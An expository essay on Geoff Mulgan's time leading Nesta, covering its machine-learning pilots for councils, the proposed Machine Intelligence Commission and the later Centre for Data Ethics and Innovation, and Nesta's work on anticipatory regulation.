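# Geoff Mulgan's leadership of Nesta and its agenda on AI and technology governance

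## Mulgan, Nesta and its work on data and public services

Geoff Mulgan is a British policy adviser and writer who ran Nesta, a UK charity that funds, tests and studies innovation, from 2011 to 2019. During that time, companies and governments began to use machine learning widely. Machine learning software finds patterns in data and uses them to predict or decide, instead of following rules written by hand. Mulgan thought public institutions were falling behind. In 2016 he proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission, a public body that would examine algorithms in the public interest. From 2017 Nesta promoted "anticipatory regulation", in which regulators engage with a new technology early, test rules in practice and revise them often. Mulgan also wrote about collective intelligence, the ability of groups, often helped by machines, to observe, reason and decide better than their members could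 alone. Over the same period, Nesta staff tested machine learning on public services, with much more modest results than hoped.

### From public body to charity

A Labour government created Nesta, but Oakley, Hesmondhalgh and Lee (2014), in *The national trust for talent?*, traced the idea to the last years of John Major's Conservative administration. One of its champions, the film-maker David Puttnam, thought Britain was good at inventing things but bad at turning them into products people could buy. The National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts (then written NESTA) opened in 1998 with £250 million from the National Lottery, and received a further £75 million of Lottery money from 2006. The endowment let NESTA back risky work for years without waiting on each government budget, but it was still a public body, and the culture secretary appointed its trustees.

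The coalition government announced in October 2010 that it would end that status. Mulgan arrived the following year and carried out a change ministers had already decided on. The public body ceased to exist on 1 April 2012. According to the government's notice, *Nesta becomes an independent charity*, the Lottery endowment, by then worth £321 million, passed to a separate trust with Nesta as its sole trustee and an outside lawyer, the "Protector", overseeing its administration. The trust invests the money to fund Nesta's activities.

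In its own history, Nesta says its purpose also changed under Mulgan, from pursuing innovation as a goal in itself to using it to tackle social problems, with much more work in public services and the voluntary sector. The new charity could speak freely to ministers but had no regulatory power, so it relied on money, experiments and persuasion.

Mulgan's earlier career helps explain why he turned so readily to new institutions. He took a doctorate in telecommunications and lectured on the subject soon after Britain had privatised its telephone monopoly and set up a specialist regulator for it. He later founded the think tank Demos. Between 1997 and 2004, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's profile *Professor Sir Geoff Mulgan*, he held several posts in Tony Blair's government, including head of policy in the Prime Minister's office and director of the Strategy Unit, which worked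 on long-term policy. He then spent seven years as the first chief executive of the Young Foundation, a centre for social innovation that studied and launched new ventures.

### What Nesta did with AI

Mulgan summarised Nesta's AI work in an undated article for the foundation, evidently from late 2017. He argued that strong institutions were developing the technology but very few were attending seriously to its human and social side. Nesta had invested in Featurespace, whose software tracks fraud, and CogBooks, which uses AI to adapt teaching to each student. The article doesn't give the size of these investments or their returns, so it is evidence of little beyond where Nesta invested.

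Nesta's researchers also used machine learning themselves. They collected text from company websites and online job adverts as an alternative to official business surveys, and used it to track the growth of new industries, sort jobs by the skills they require and map local economies, including Wales's. Nesta also held public debates and a festival, FutureFest, and its staff discussed AI strategy with the governments of Estonia, Germany, France, the UK and the United Arab Emirates.

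The boldest claim in Mulgan's article is that government pilots in London and Essex were using machine learning on past cases of housing violations and modern slavery (forced or exploited labour) to help predict future ones. The pilots' reports only partly support this. Mulgan's name is not on the reports, which were written by his government innovation team and, for London, officials at City Hall.

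### Looking for unlicensed houses in London

The pilots copied an idea from New York, where Mayor Michael Bloomberg's administration had set up an Office of Data Analytics. Such an office combines records from separate public bodies so that staff can see where to act. Nesta began a London version in 2016 with the Greater London Authority (GLA, the regional government), twelve boroughs and a private firm, ASI Data Science.

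The boroughs suggested twenty problems, which Nesta and the GLA cut to six. Officials from fifteen boroughs scored those six on the money that solving them might save, the data available, the chance of results within about two months, and how far the work could avoid personal data. Procurement and waste each scored 13.5 and housing scored 13, but the steering group judged housing the most workable.

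The target was unlicensed "houses in multiple occupation". Under the rules of the time, a landlord needed a licence for a building of three or more storeys where five or more people from at least two households shared a kitchen or bathroom. By official estimates, some boroughs had as many as 15,000 such houses, of which only 10–20% were licensed. The unlicensed ones included some of the worst housing in the city. If a model could rank properties by how likely they were to be unlicensed shared houses, inspectors would know which ones to visit.

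The inspectors first listed the signs they looked for, such as a tall or old building or a flat above a shop. Westminster then supplied 44 datasets related to those signs, including noise complaints, antisocial behaviour, council tax bands, housing benefit claims and dumped rubbish. ASI matched the records to individual properties and compared them with the shared houses the council already knew about.

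The council knew which properties were definitely shared houses, but hardly any that definitely were not, so ASI chose the balanced random forest, a method common in fraud detection. It trains many decision trees on different samples of the data, gives the rare cases extra weight in each sample so that the common ones do not dominate, and combines the trees' votes.

The first version of the model looked promising. It recognised half of Westminster's known shared houses, flagged only 671 properties in the borough, and drew 90% of its predictive power from four of its 40 features. Midway through the pilot, Eddie Copeland, Nesta's director of government innovation, wrote in Nesta's *London Office of Data Analytics pilot* that the model was "500 per cent more accurate" than picking a property at random. That improvement is less impressive when shared houses are rare. If one property in 200 were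 a shared house, a sixfold improvement would still mean that inspectors found only three in every 100 properties they visited.

Recognising known houses is also easier than finding unknown ones, since landlords who hide from the council may leave different traces in its records from landlords who apply for a licence. The team could not check accuracy in the usual way because the data was only partly labelled, so it planned a randomised controlled trial. Inspectors would visit some properties from the model's list and others from the borough's normal sources, without knowing which was which.

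Most boroughs never reached that stage. One sent no data and another sent too little to build a model. Two had too few known shared houses to train on. In four more, the model recognised enough of the known houses but flagged far too many others. Of the remaining four, only Westminster met the original threshold, and the team had to relax it to include the other three. The trial's comparison group then required some boroughs to double their inspections. This proved too onerous, so they checked only the model's list and found no licensable shared houses.

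Nesta and the GLA reported this plainly in Nesta's *Piloting the London Office of Data Analytics* (December 2017). They did not say how many properties were visited, so it is hard to tell whether the model was useless or barely tested. They attributed the result mostly to problems with records. Council systems identified the same property in different ways, often failed to separate flats from houses, and could not distinguish rented homes from owner-occupied ones. Copeland, a co-author, had written during the pilot that differing data standards were "no barrier" to joint projects, but the final report lists a lack of standardisation among its main lessons.

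One borough, Barking and Dagenham, tried again. Its analysts found that about 50 of its roughly 300 known shared houses were new flats on a single site with hardly any records, which had skewed the first model. They removed these flats, chose their data more carefully and found that the number of habitable rooms, the number of occupants, turnover on the electoral register and council tax reductions were the best predictors. The property at the top of the new list turned out to be an unlicensed shared house, which is encouraging but is only one case.

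City Hall also continued its work, and in 2017 the mayor, Sadiq Khan, set up a permanent City Data Analytics Programme, which raised £365,000, including gifts in kind. Nesta reported that those running the programme decided against relying on outside data scientists because they were expensive and the public sector did not retain what they learned. Khan later approved £150,000 of government grant money for a new tool to find unlicensed houses, due by October 2019. The decision paper, Mayor of London's *MD2416 Pan-London HMO identifier tool*, describes many boroughs as still relying heavily on complaints, which suggests that the earlier models had changed little in practice.

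Looking back on the programme, Nesta nevertheless wrote of "the success of the pilot". The pilot failed as a way of finding unlicensed houses, but it had some success in getting councils to work together. Five boroughs drafted an agreement under which all twelve could share data, and a permanent office followed.

### The North East and Essex

A second pilot, in the North East of England, went wrong for a different reason. From late 2016 Nesta and local authorities there gathered data on alcohol abuse and put it on a regional map, but nobody could say what any local service would do differently because of it. Nesta responded by tightening its method so that a team would first name a specific problem, then decide what action to take, then design a data product to support that action, and only then look for data.

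Work in Essex started in June 2017 with a workshop on exploitative employers. The police, the county council and their partners wanted to combine data from safety and fire inspections with police intelligence to identify the businesses most likely to be exploiting workers, and they leaned towards using a predictive algorithm. Mulgan's description therefore matched the plan at the time, but not what happened afterwards.

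Nesta's team spent months on interviews, workshops and an ethical review before building anything. Michelle Eaton and Camilla Bertoncin set out the findings in Nesta's *The Essex Centre for Data Analytics Pilot*. Modern slavery had been classified as an offence only since 2015, so there were few prosecutions to learn from. Police records were hard to tie to particular businesses. The good intelligence police did have concerned trades they already suspected, such as car washes and nail salons. Inspectors relying on a model trained on it would have returned to the same places and missed exploitation elsewhere.

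Nesta recommended dropping the prediction, and the partners agreed. They instead built a tool that lets officials look up a business's history with the police, the fire service, trading standards and food hygiene inspectors, along with a score for the severity of any crimes. Nesta offered no evidence on whether inspections improved, and the team never managed to hold a design workshop with the people who would use the tool. Still, Essex seems the better run of the two pilots, because the team discovered that its data were inadequate before it sent anyone out on a visit.

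The Essex Centre for Data Analytics formally opened in June 2019 and was still active in February 2026, when it redrafted its ethics committee's rules in *Data, AI and Digital Ethics Committee*. By 2019, Nesta had counted at least nine such offices around the UK, up from none when it began, but evidence that they worked was slower to emerge.

### Forecasting skills for 2030

*The Future of Skills*, Nesta's largest piece of research on automation, came out in September 2017. Hasan Bakhshi of Nesta wrote it with Jonathan Downing and Michael Osborne of Oxford University and Philippe Schneider, an independent researcher. The education company Pearson was a partner and the publisher. Mulgan is among those thanked in the acknowledgements for support and comments. In his own article, he called the study the most ambitious and detailed of its kind to date.

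Most forecasters at the time considered only which jobs machines could do. Bakhshi and colleagues also wanted to account for ageing, globalisation, urbanisation, inequality, political uncertainty and the green economy. At workshops in Boston and London in October 2016, they briefed experts on these trends and asked them whether demand for particular occupations would grow, shrink or stay the same by 2030, and how sure they were of their answers. The first ten occupations were chosen at random. An algorithm chose the next two sets of ten, each time picking the occupations for which its predictions were least certain, so that the experts' answers would improve those predictions as much as possible.

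The researchers then trained a model on those 30 answers. It predicted the prospects of every other occupation from its scores in a US government database, which rates occupations on 120 skills, abilities and areas of knowledge. For Britain, the team matched the American scores to the closest British jobs.

| Prospects to 2030 | Share of workforce |
|---|---|
| In occupations likely to grow as a share of employment | about 10% |
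| In occupations likely to shrink | about 20% |
| Uncertain | about 70% |

The model predicted good prospects for education, health care and other public sector work in both countries, though its prediction for US health care was less certain. It predicted poor prospects for manufacturing production and administrative work. Among skills, it ranked judgement, originality and an understanding of other people above physical abilities such as stamina.

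The 20% figure attracted attention because it was far below the best-known estimate, which Osborne had produced with Carl Frey, that 47% of US employment was at risk. Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs machines could technically take over, while the 2017 study estimated which occupations would shrink as a share of employment once other factors were included. The 2017 model was trained on expert opinion about 30 occupations, not on actual outcomes, so its forecasts extrapolate from what experts in two cities believed in 2016.

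The 70% figure also needs care, because some of the uncertainty comes from the method. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledged that their 120 features made occupations look less alike, which made the model's predictions less certain when it applied a judgement about one occupation to another. In Nesta's *Are robots taking our jobs?*, Bakhshi and Schneider took this uncertainty as a hopeful sign that workers could improve their chances with the right training. Pearson, which sells education, had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It may still be right, but a model's uncertainty about a job is weak evidence that training will save it.

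### Digital democracy and learning machines

Mulgan co-wrote Nesta's 2017 report on digital democracy with Julie Simon, Theo Bass and Victoria Boelman. One of its cases was vTaiwan, through which Taiwanese officials, volunteers and members of the public work on proposed rules together, online and in person. vTaiwan has used pol.is, software that lets people vote to agree or disagree with one another's short statements. It groups participants by how they vote and shows which statements have support across the groups. Machine learning here helps people find common ground and leaves the decision to them, which is close to what Mulgan meant by collective intelligence.

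Nesta's work on the risks of algorithms began with *Machines That Learn in the Wild*, a 2015 report by staff member Harry Armstrong that surveyed the kinds of learning algorithm and how they had been used. In 2016 Nesta followed it with a workshop and a series of articles called "The shadow of the smart machine", on how decisions made by algorithms would affect society and who should be responsible when something went wrong.

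## The proposal for a Machine Intelligence Commission, 2016, and what became of it

In February 2016 Mulgan gave a talk at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science, and turned it into a paper, *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*. He argued that powerful new algorithms were arriving while it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done."

Mulgan proposed a public institution that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" the development of algorithms, machine learning tools and uses of big data. In his later overview of Nesta's AI work, he added that it would guide norms and rules and have "some formal powers of investigation and action". That wording leaves unclear whether a company could refuse to show the commission its system, which is the most important practical question.

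Mulgan wanted the commission to make experimentation easier. A few months after the paper, in a speech that helped launch a government ethics guide for data scientists, he said that good commissions do this by striking a proportionate balance between freedom and restraint and by helping people think through what is possible and desirable. Nesta published the speech as *Political arithmetic*.

### The argument from trust

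Mulgan's case has four steps:

1. Society will get the full benefit of these tools only if the public trusts them.
2. The public is right to be wary, because big institutions have been careless with data before.
3. Informed trust therefore depends on an institution that can examine the technology and influence its course.
4. Private firms cannot fill that role, because the problems are public ones and the rules must involve accountable public power.

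If governments ignored the matter, he expected periodic public backlashes that would make the benefits much harder to reap.

He argued from past cases, citing human fertilisation, biotech and energy as fields that had earned trust and built industries, and GM crops and personal health data as fields where a lack of trust had held back progress.

Human fertilisation is the best of these cases. In the early 1980s the philosopher Mary Warnock led a government inquiry into the ethics of IVF. Parliament followed in 1990 with a law creating the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses and inspects fertility clinics and embryo research. Both have since grown in Britain. But a clinic cannot operate without the Authority's licence, so people may trust the system because the Authority can close bad clinics as well as inspect them.

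GM crops fit the argument less well than they seem to. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist, told MPs in 2016 that the approach to GM plants did "not really engage the public early and quickly enough". That may be true, but from the early 1990s an official committee of scientists assessed applications to grow the crops outdoors, and many people objected anyway. Mulgan counts energy among the successes, but nuclear power raises the same difficulty. Britain has had nuclear safety inspectors with licensing powers since 1960, and the industry has stayed controversial.

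Disputes over health data support Mulgan's case better. NHS England's care.data scheme was meant to pool patients' GP records, but NHS England paused it in 2014 after complaints that patients had not been properly told, and abandoned it in 2016. In spring 2016, newspapers also questioned how much NHS patient data Google DeepMind could see and whether patients had agreed. It was left to journalists to raise these questions because no public body was routinely asking them in advance, which is the gap Mulgan described.

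Trust also seems to depend on whether people see any benefit. Roger Taylor, who later chaired the government's data ethics centre, drew on its surveys in *Reflections from Roger Taylor* (2021). They showed that belief in effective regulation was key to public trust, but also that only 8% of people thought the government's use of data about them benefited them directly. Taylor believed this second finding best explained why trust in government use of data was so fragile. Mulgan had said in 2016 that people would share even sensitive data if they could see a benefit. So inspection probably helps, but it cannot make people trust a service they find useless.

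The argument was still current when Margetts and Mökander (2025), in *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, presented a Tony Blair Institute paper warning that a lack of trust would undermine the government's plans for growth.

### The royal commission he had in mind

Mulgan wanted his commission to have powers like those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing panel of experts that advised British governments from 1970 to 2011. The Royal Commission could choose its own subjects, and its royal warrant authorised it to call for witnesses and documents and to visit sites. It could not set standards, grant licences or punish anyone, and any influence it had came from its reports. In 1983, for example, it recommended a move to unleaded petrol, and ministers accepted almost at once.

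This makes the proposal more modest than the word "inspect" suggests. It also means that Mulgan's strongest evidence came from the fertility regulator, a body with much more power than his model, the Royal Commission. Clinics have to satisfy their regulator, but a polluter criticised by the Royal Commission could wait to see whether ministers acted.

The model was also easy to abolish. The coalition government that ended NESTA's status as a public body closed the Royal Commission in 2011.

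### What Parliament recommended

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016. It received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. Its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, came out in October and quoted Mulgan's "no-one's job" line. The MPs found ethics initiatives at Google DeepMind, the engineers' association IEEE and the European Parliament, but could not tell whether any of these organisations were learning from one another.

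The committee also had a rival proposal to consider. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which study threats to humanity's survival, joined two other groups in asking for a "Warnock-style" commission. Warnock's inquiry reported and disbanded, leaving Parliament to legislate, whereas Mulgan wanted a permanent body. A permanent body suits a technology that keeps changing, but Warnock's inquiry led to a law and a regulator, and the Royal Commission's model does not guarantee either.

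The MPs recommended a Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute. It would set out principles for developing and using AI, advise the government on any regulation needed and encourage public debate. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and members of the public as well as engineers. The commission would be permanent, as Mulgan wanted, but the recommendation included no inspection powers. The committee thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" but wanted careful scrutiny of the ethical and legal issues to begin at once.

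According to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016), the Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the idea within days, and the government replied to the report in January 2017. The Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's signal that it would draw on expert advice about principles and regulation. The government never set up the commission at the Turing. Mulgan was still arguing for his own version in a Cambridge lecture in June 2017. CSaP's *Dr S T Lee Public Policy Lecture 2017* (2017) reports his warning that without such a body, crises and scandals would probably become a major barrier to progress.

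### Did the government adopt Nesta's proposal?

In the November 2017 Budget the chancellor confirmed plans for a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). Nesta said in 2018 that its proposed commission was "now being implemented by the government" in the form of the CDEI.

Many others could have said something similar. Earlier in 2016 the same Commons committee had called for a Council of Data Ethics, and the government had agreed to one. The Royal Statistical Society had also campaigned for such a council. The Royal Society (2016) was already reviewing the governance of data and machine learning with the British Academy when the MPs reported, and in June 2017 the two academies recommended a new body to oversee the whole field. The Conservatives' 2017 manifesto promised a commission on the use and ethics of data. By December 2017 the think tank IPPR, in *Managing automation* (2017),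 was calling for new public institutions to regulate automation. Mulgan's proposal was early and specific, but there is no good reason to credit the CDEI mainly to him.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also differed from what Mulgan had asked for. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) set out its design in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the government's response to a public consultation.

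| | Machine Intelligence Commission, as Mulgan proposed it | CDEI, as the government created it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Inspect and influence algorithms; take part in public debate | Analyse risks and opportunities; identify good practice; advise government |
| Powers | "Some formal powers of investigation and action" | No power to demand information or enforce rules |
| Independence | A standing royal commission as the model | An advisory committee of DCMS, with the department's civil servants as staff |
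| Legal basis | A royal warrant, if it followed the model | None in statute; ministers promised one later |

The CDEI's chair had to agree each year's work with the culture secretary, and the government chose its first two subjects, online targeting and bias in algorithmic decisions. As safeguards, the government had to answer substantive recommendations within six months, the centre's reports would be public, and Parliament would see an annual account of its work.

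Over 100 organisations and individuals responded to the consultation, and Nesta hosted one of the discussions. Most respondents agreed the centre should not be a regulator. Some suggested it might eventually need legal powers, such as the power to request information. Charities and academics worried it would struggle to challenge unethical practice while staying close to industry. DCMS answered that an interim centre would let ministers test what the job required before they legislated, which was reasonable as long as they eventually legislated.

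Nesta's statement is about half right. The Royal Commission also only advised, so the CDEI's lack of enforcement powers is not a major departure from Mulgan's model. The larger departures are its dependence on a government department and its lack of any right to examine systems. The government adopted the advice and public discussion but left out inspection, the part Mulgan expected to earn the public's trust.

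Enforcement stayed with existing regulators. In its response to the consultation, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) pointed out that the Commissioner already enforced data protection law. That law applies to personal data, so it covers many algorithms but provides little protection against systems that cause harm without using such data.

The Commons committee welcomed the new centre in its 2018 report, *Algorithms in decision-making*. *How should the Government ensure responsible use of algorithms?* records that the MPs wanted the CDEI to evaluate tools for detecting bias and to examine how to require explanations good enough for a reasonable person to challenge an algorithm's decision. To do either job well, the CDEI would need to study real systems, which it could see only if their owners agreed.

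### Whether AI needs a body of its own

Many people thought a dedicated AI regulator would be a mistake. The trade association techUK told the Commons inquiry in 2016 that over-regulation could stall or even stifle innovation. The roboticist Rob Buckingham, speaking about driverless cars, warned against too much red tape before anyone knew what the problems were. In *AI in the UK* (2018), a House of Lords committee also rejected general AI regulation for the time being, preferring to rely on each sector's regulators.

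Taylor stated this position most clearly when he left the CDEI in 2021. He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that the problems of driverless vehicles have little in common with those of medical diagnosis or harmful online content. He therefore wanted each sector's regulator to lead, with a central expert body to support and coordinate them. *Ethics for AI* (2020) went further and asked why policy should single out AI at all, since people also rely on inherited and learned "algorithms" that perform worse than machines at some tasks.

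Clear rules can support innovation, which weakens the claim that regulation deters it. Farmer and Parker (2021) argued in *Regulate to innovate*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that the UK needed clear rules to embrace AI on terms that benefit people. Taylor, who opposed a new regulator, agreed with much of this. He compared AI to a drug rather than a bicycle, because buyers cannot judge it by trying it. Without agreed standards of evidence, they cannot tell a good product from a bogus one, and uncertainty about the rules also puts people off adopting AI.

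Mulgan replied to the sector-regulator argument in 2024, in *Designing new public institutions for the UK in the 2020s and beyond*. He wrote that issues such as facial recognition and legal liability cut across sectors, and that experience with past technologies suggests existing institutions are unlikely to be enough. The car, for example, eventually required separate arrangements for licensing vehicles, testing drivers, building roads, controlling emissions and managing parking. The comparison is a good one, but it supports having several specialised bodies and offers little support for a single AI regulator.

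The two sides were closer than the argument suggests. Taylor wanted a central body of experts, and the commission Mulgan proposed in 2016 did not have to replace any sector regulator. They disagreed about whether anyone needed new powers to look inside the systems. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness argued for such powers, saying that regulators need both technical skills and a legal right to get in and assess algorithms against specific standards. That case has become stronger since companies began selling the same general-purpose model to hospitals, banks and schools. A health regulator can check how a hospital uses the model, but it is badly placed to examine the model itself.

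### The CDEI's decline

The centre published major reports on algorithmic bias and online targeting, and it helped the police, the recruitment industry and the Cabinet Office design ways of governing their own systems. Taylor told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that it could also recommend changes in the law and point out where regulators needed stronger powers. In *AI ethics and the limits of code(s)*, Mulgan (2019) praised the centre for studying targeted advertising, which he saw as the kind of live question that deserved attention, but he thought the wider AI ethics profession had achieved "not much" compared with journalists, activists and officials.

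By 2021 Taylor felt that Britain had "lost ground" on its ambition to lead the debate, which he put down to the pandemic, Brexit and a change of government. The promised statute never came. In February 2024 the government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "ethics" from the title and adding "adoption". In its announcement, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) described the unit as one of its directorates and said the new name better reflected the unit's mission.

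The unit lasted less than a year under that name. In January 2025 DSIT divided its work among three of its own teams, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Work on the public sector's use of AI went to the Government Digital Service, testing and assurance of AI products to the AI Opportunities Unit, and research on public attitudes to a digital inclusion team. The minister Ian Murray later told Parliament that the change of name had not altered the body's remit, though its functions had evolved over time (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025).

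Mulgan judged in 2024 that the CDEI "never won political engagement". He thought institutions tended to survive when they had a moral purpose, a reputation for competence and strong relationships, sometimes including a direct one with the public. The CDEI had competent staff but little public profile, and because it had no statutory basis, ministers could rename it and break it up by announcement. A royal commission would not necessarily have fared better, given what happened to the one Mulgan admired.

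### Who can inspect a model in 2026

No UK body has a general right to inspect AI models. The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models by agreement with their developers. The data protection regulator can demand information and carry out compulsory audits under the Data Protection Act 2018, but only where a system processes personal data. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can make online platforms show how their algorithms work under the Online Safety Act 2023. In the EU, the European Commission has had a legal right to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The right to evaluate is close to what Mulgan asked for in 2016, but the fines go well beyond any power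 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution had.

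## Anticipatory regulation, from 2017

A year after proposing the Machine Intelligence Commission, Mulgan argued in *Anticipatory regulation* (2017) that existing regulators were following a doctrine designed for slower-changing industries.

That doctrine dated from the 1970s. Governments set up regulators at arm's length from ministers, hoping to replace the whims of officials with rational rules that were constant, simple and predictable. Regulators set the rules and let companies compete to find the best use for new ideas, without trying to guess where a technology was heading. Mulgan thought this still worked fairly well in stable industries.

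He argued that the doctrine failed elsewhere for two reasons. First, regulators had assumed they could ignore a new product until many people used it, and new companies had assumed they didn't need to talk to regulators until they were large. Companies that grow very fast undermine both assumptions. Second, the doctrine gave electricity, post, phones and gas separate regulators, while digital companies worked across several sectors. The 2003 law governing Ofcom originally mentioned "broadcasting" almost 500 times but did not mention "internet".

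Mulgan wanted regulators to revise their rules often and to test new ideas where failure would do little damage. They would need to understand business models as well as technology, work across sectors, and consult widely, as vTaiwan did, rather than hear only from a handful of big firms. He expected regulation to become more complicated, with detailed rules beneath simple principles. He also thought regulators could not avoid politics, because no calculation can settle how a new industry ought to develop.

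Those are the essay's seven points, and they also appear in a second copy, Innovation Growth Lab's *Anticipatory regulation* (2017). But *A working model for anticipatory regulation*, a Nesta working paper from later that year, credits Mulgan with "ten elements of an emerging regulatory tool kit". Later writers cite Nesta's own version of the essay under a title that refers to "10 ways" for governments to keep up, so he probably lengthened the list.

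### The loss of predictability

Continuously adapting regulation could discourage investment, because companies invest more readily when they know the rules will last. Mulgan accepted that there would be trade-offs but thought the benefits might outweigh them. The working paper suggested that regulators, companies and the public agree on where they want a technology to be in 10 to 20 years, so that everyone knows the direction even when the details change.

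Mealings, Torres Alam and Dyson (2025) reviewed anticipatory regulation for Challenge Works, the part of Nesta that runs innovation prizes. They reported continuing complaints that flexible rules had left companies too unsure of their position to act. They also mentioned ministers' changes to the date for ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars, which many people blame for deterring investment. Those changes were political reversals and had little to do with learning from trials, but a company deciding whether to build a factory may not care why the rule changed. Fixed review dates would help because companies would know when a rule might change.

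### Three ways to regulate a drone

Harry Armstrong and Jen Rae, who wrote the working paper, sorted the new methods into three modes.

| | Advisory | Adaptive | Anticipatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Help new products comply with existing rules | Adapt existing rules to support new products | Develop rules and standards in stages as a field emerges |
| Outcome | The product changes | The product, the service and the rules change | A better understanding of the technology's effects and the rules it needs |
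| Participants | Regulator, innovators and businesses | The same, plus others with a stake in the industry | Also other industries, cities, charities and citizens |
| Time horizon | Short, with fairly well-known risks | Between the two | Long, with uncertain risks |

To illustrate all three modes, suppose a company wants to inspect bridges by drone. In the advisory mode, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) would help the company change its equipment or procedures until its flights met the existing rules.

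Carrying dangerous goods by drone required the adaptive mode because, according to Mealings and colleagues, no country had rules for it. The CAA worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency and a packaging company to develop a crash-proof container and, at the same time, a way of certifying it.

The anticipatory mode is for questions that arise before anyone operates a drone fleet, such as how much noise a city will tolerate, who controls the routes and what drones may film. The CAA would study these with councils, police, hospitals and residents. It would also have to work with other regulators. For example, the CAA is responsible for a drone in flight, but the Health and Safety Executive is responsible for a load it drops. Mulgan suggested giving one agency the lead for a fixed period in such cases.

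Nesta used "anticipatory" for both the third mode and the whole approach, so a regulator that only advises companies on existing rules can claim to practise anticipatory regulation. In 2017, Armstrong and Rae found little evidence that any regulator worked in all three modes.

### The six principles of 2019

Armstrong and Rae developed the idea with their colleague Chris Gorst in Nesta's *Renewing Regulation* (2019). They said they were not asking for more regulation or less, and set out six principles:

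- Inclusive and collaborative: regulators involve the public and borrow expertise they lack. When the US road safety regulator could not test the software in Toyota cars, it called in NASA.
- Future-facing: they look out for changes and test their policies against several possible futures.
- Proactive: they engage with new companies early, through advice centres, open data or trials.
- Iterative: they test a rule and revise it, sometimes with a "sunset clause" that makes the rule expire on a set date.
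- Outcomes-based: they set a goal, let companies choose how to meet it and check that they do.
- Experimental: they let different places try different approaches before settling national standards.

The outcomes-based principle had a bad precedent in financial regulation before the 2008 crash, when regulators relied on broad principles and trusted banks' managers too much. The report's answer was closer supervision, so this kind of regulation may need more staff than enforcing a rulebook does.

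To illustrate the experimental principle, the report described American states as "regulatory laboratories" for driverless cars. California made companies apply for permission and report crashes. New York approved each car separately. Arizona had no rules, only an order from its governor telling state agencies to support testing.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. In Nesta's 2019 article *Why regulation needs an overhaul*, Mulgan wrote that the accident "was caused by human not machine error", and that Uber shelved the whole programme because it had not involved the public.

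The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the crash only partly supports him. Its final report, from November 2019, gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. But the Board also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing outside marked crossings. It had also switched off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had fitted to the car. The Board listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

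Mulgan wrote before the Board's final report appeared, but its preliminary report of May 2018 had already described the detection and the disabled braking. Uber did not abandon the programme either. It stopped testing in Arizona and resumed in Pittsburgh that December.

The crash supports the point in Mulgan's article that "a free for all would be the fastest way to kill these industries" better than it supports the lesson he drew from it, his usual one about public trust. Public meetings in Tempe would not have fixed the software, but a regulator that examined Uber's safety plan before allowing the tests might have noticed that the car depended on one person staying alert.

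### Nesta's own trials

Nesta's largest trial was in banking. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed that Britain's largest banks adopt a common standard, open banking, which lets customers share their account data with other companies. Nesta then ran the Open Up Challenge, a prize for companies that used such data to help small businesses. Nesta's *How does anticipatory regulation work?* puts the prize at £5 million. Nesta says the CMA made the big banks pay for it. Participants could test their products on anonymised data from the banks.

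The first challenges supported a dozen innovators. Open Up 2020, a £1.5 million successor for consumer services, supported 15. Its advertising campaign reached 7.7 million people, and Mealings and colleagues report that use of open banking rose tenfold among those exposed to it. They do not describe a comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise the campaign caused. They also doubt that many of the products would exist without the regulators' leadership. The rule opening up the banks' data may have mattered more than the prizes, since companies could use the data whether or not they won.

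The Flying High programme brought together the CAA, public services, companies and five city regions (Bradford, London, Preston, Southampton and the West Midlands) to plan for urban drones. The UK Government's white paper *Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019) reported that the programme had found demand for useful services such as inspecting burning buildings and responding to traffic accidents, but that regulators still had to deal with long-distance flights, noise, privacy and safety. Nesta planned to run test flights next. At that point the programme had produced plans and a list of obstacles, which were useful preparation but did not show that the services would work.

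Nesta ran its third trial, the Legal Access Challenge, with the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. They wanted to encourage technology, especially AI, that would help people and small businesses who struggled to get legal advice. Eight finalists received £50,000 each, and in April 2020 two of them won another £50,000 each. One was building a virtual assistant to answer questions about social care, and the other was building an affordable advice service for separating couples. The prizes funded development, so they are weak evidence of how many people eventually got help.

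### What the government took up

The 2017 working paper recommended that the government support regulators that wanted to experiment, for example through an innovation fund. In 2018 the government set up the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which spent £10 million on 15 projects, including the Legal Access Challenge and a "regulation lab" for self-steering ships. The government promised an independent evaluation of the fund's effect on innovation, and later opened the fund to local authorities as well.

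Nesta says its work influenced the fund. The timing and the close match make this plausible, but Nesta cites no minister or official who confirms it.

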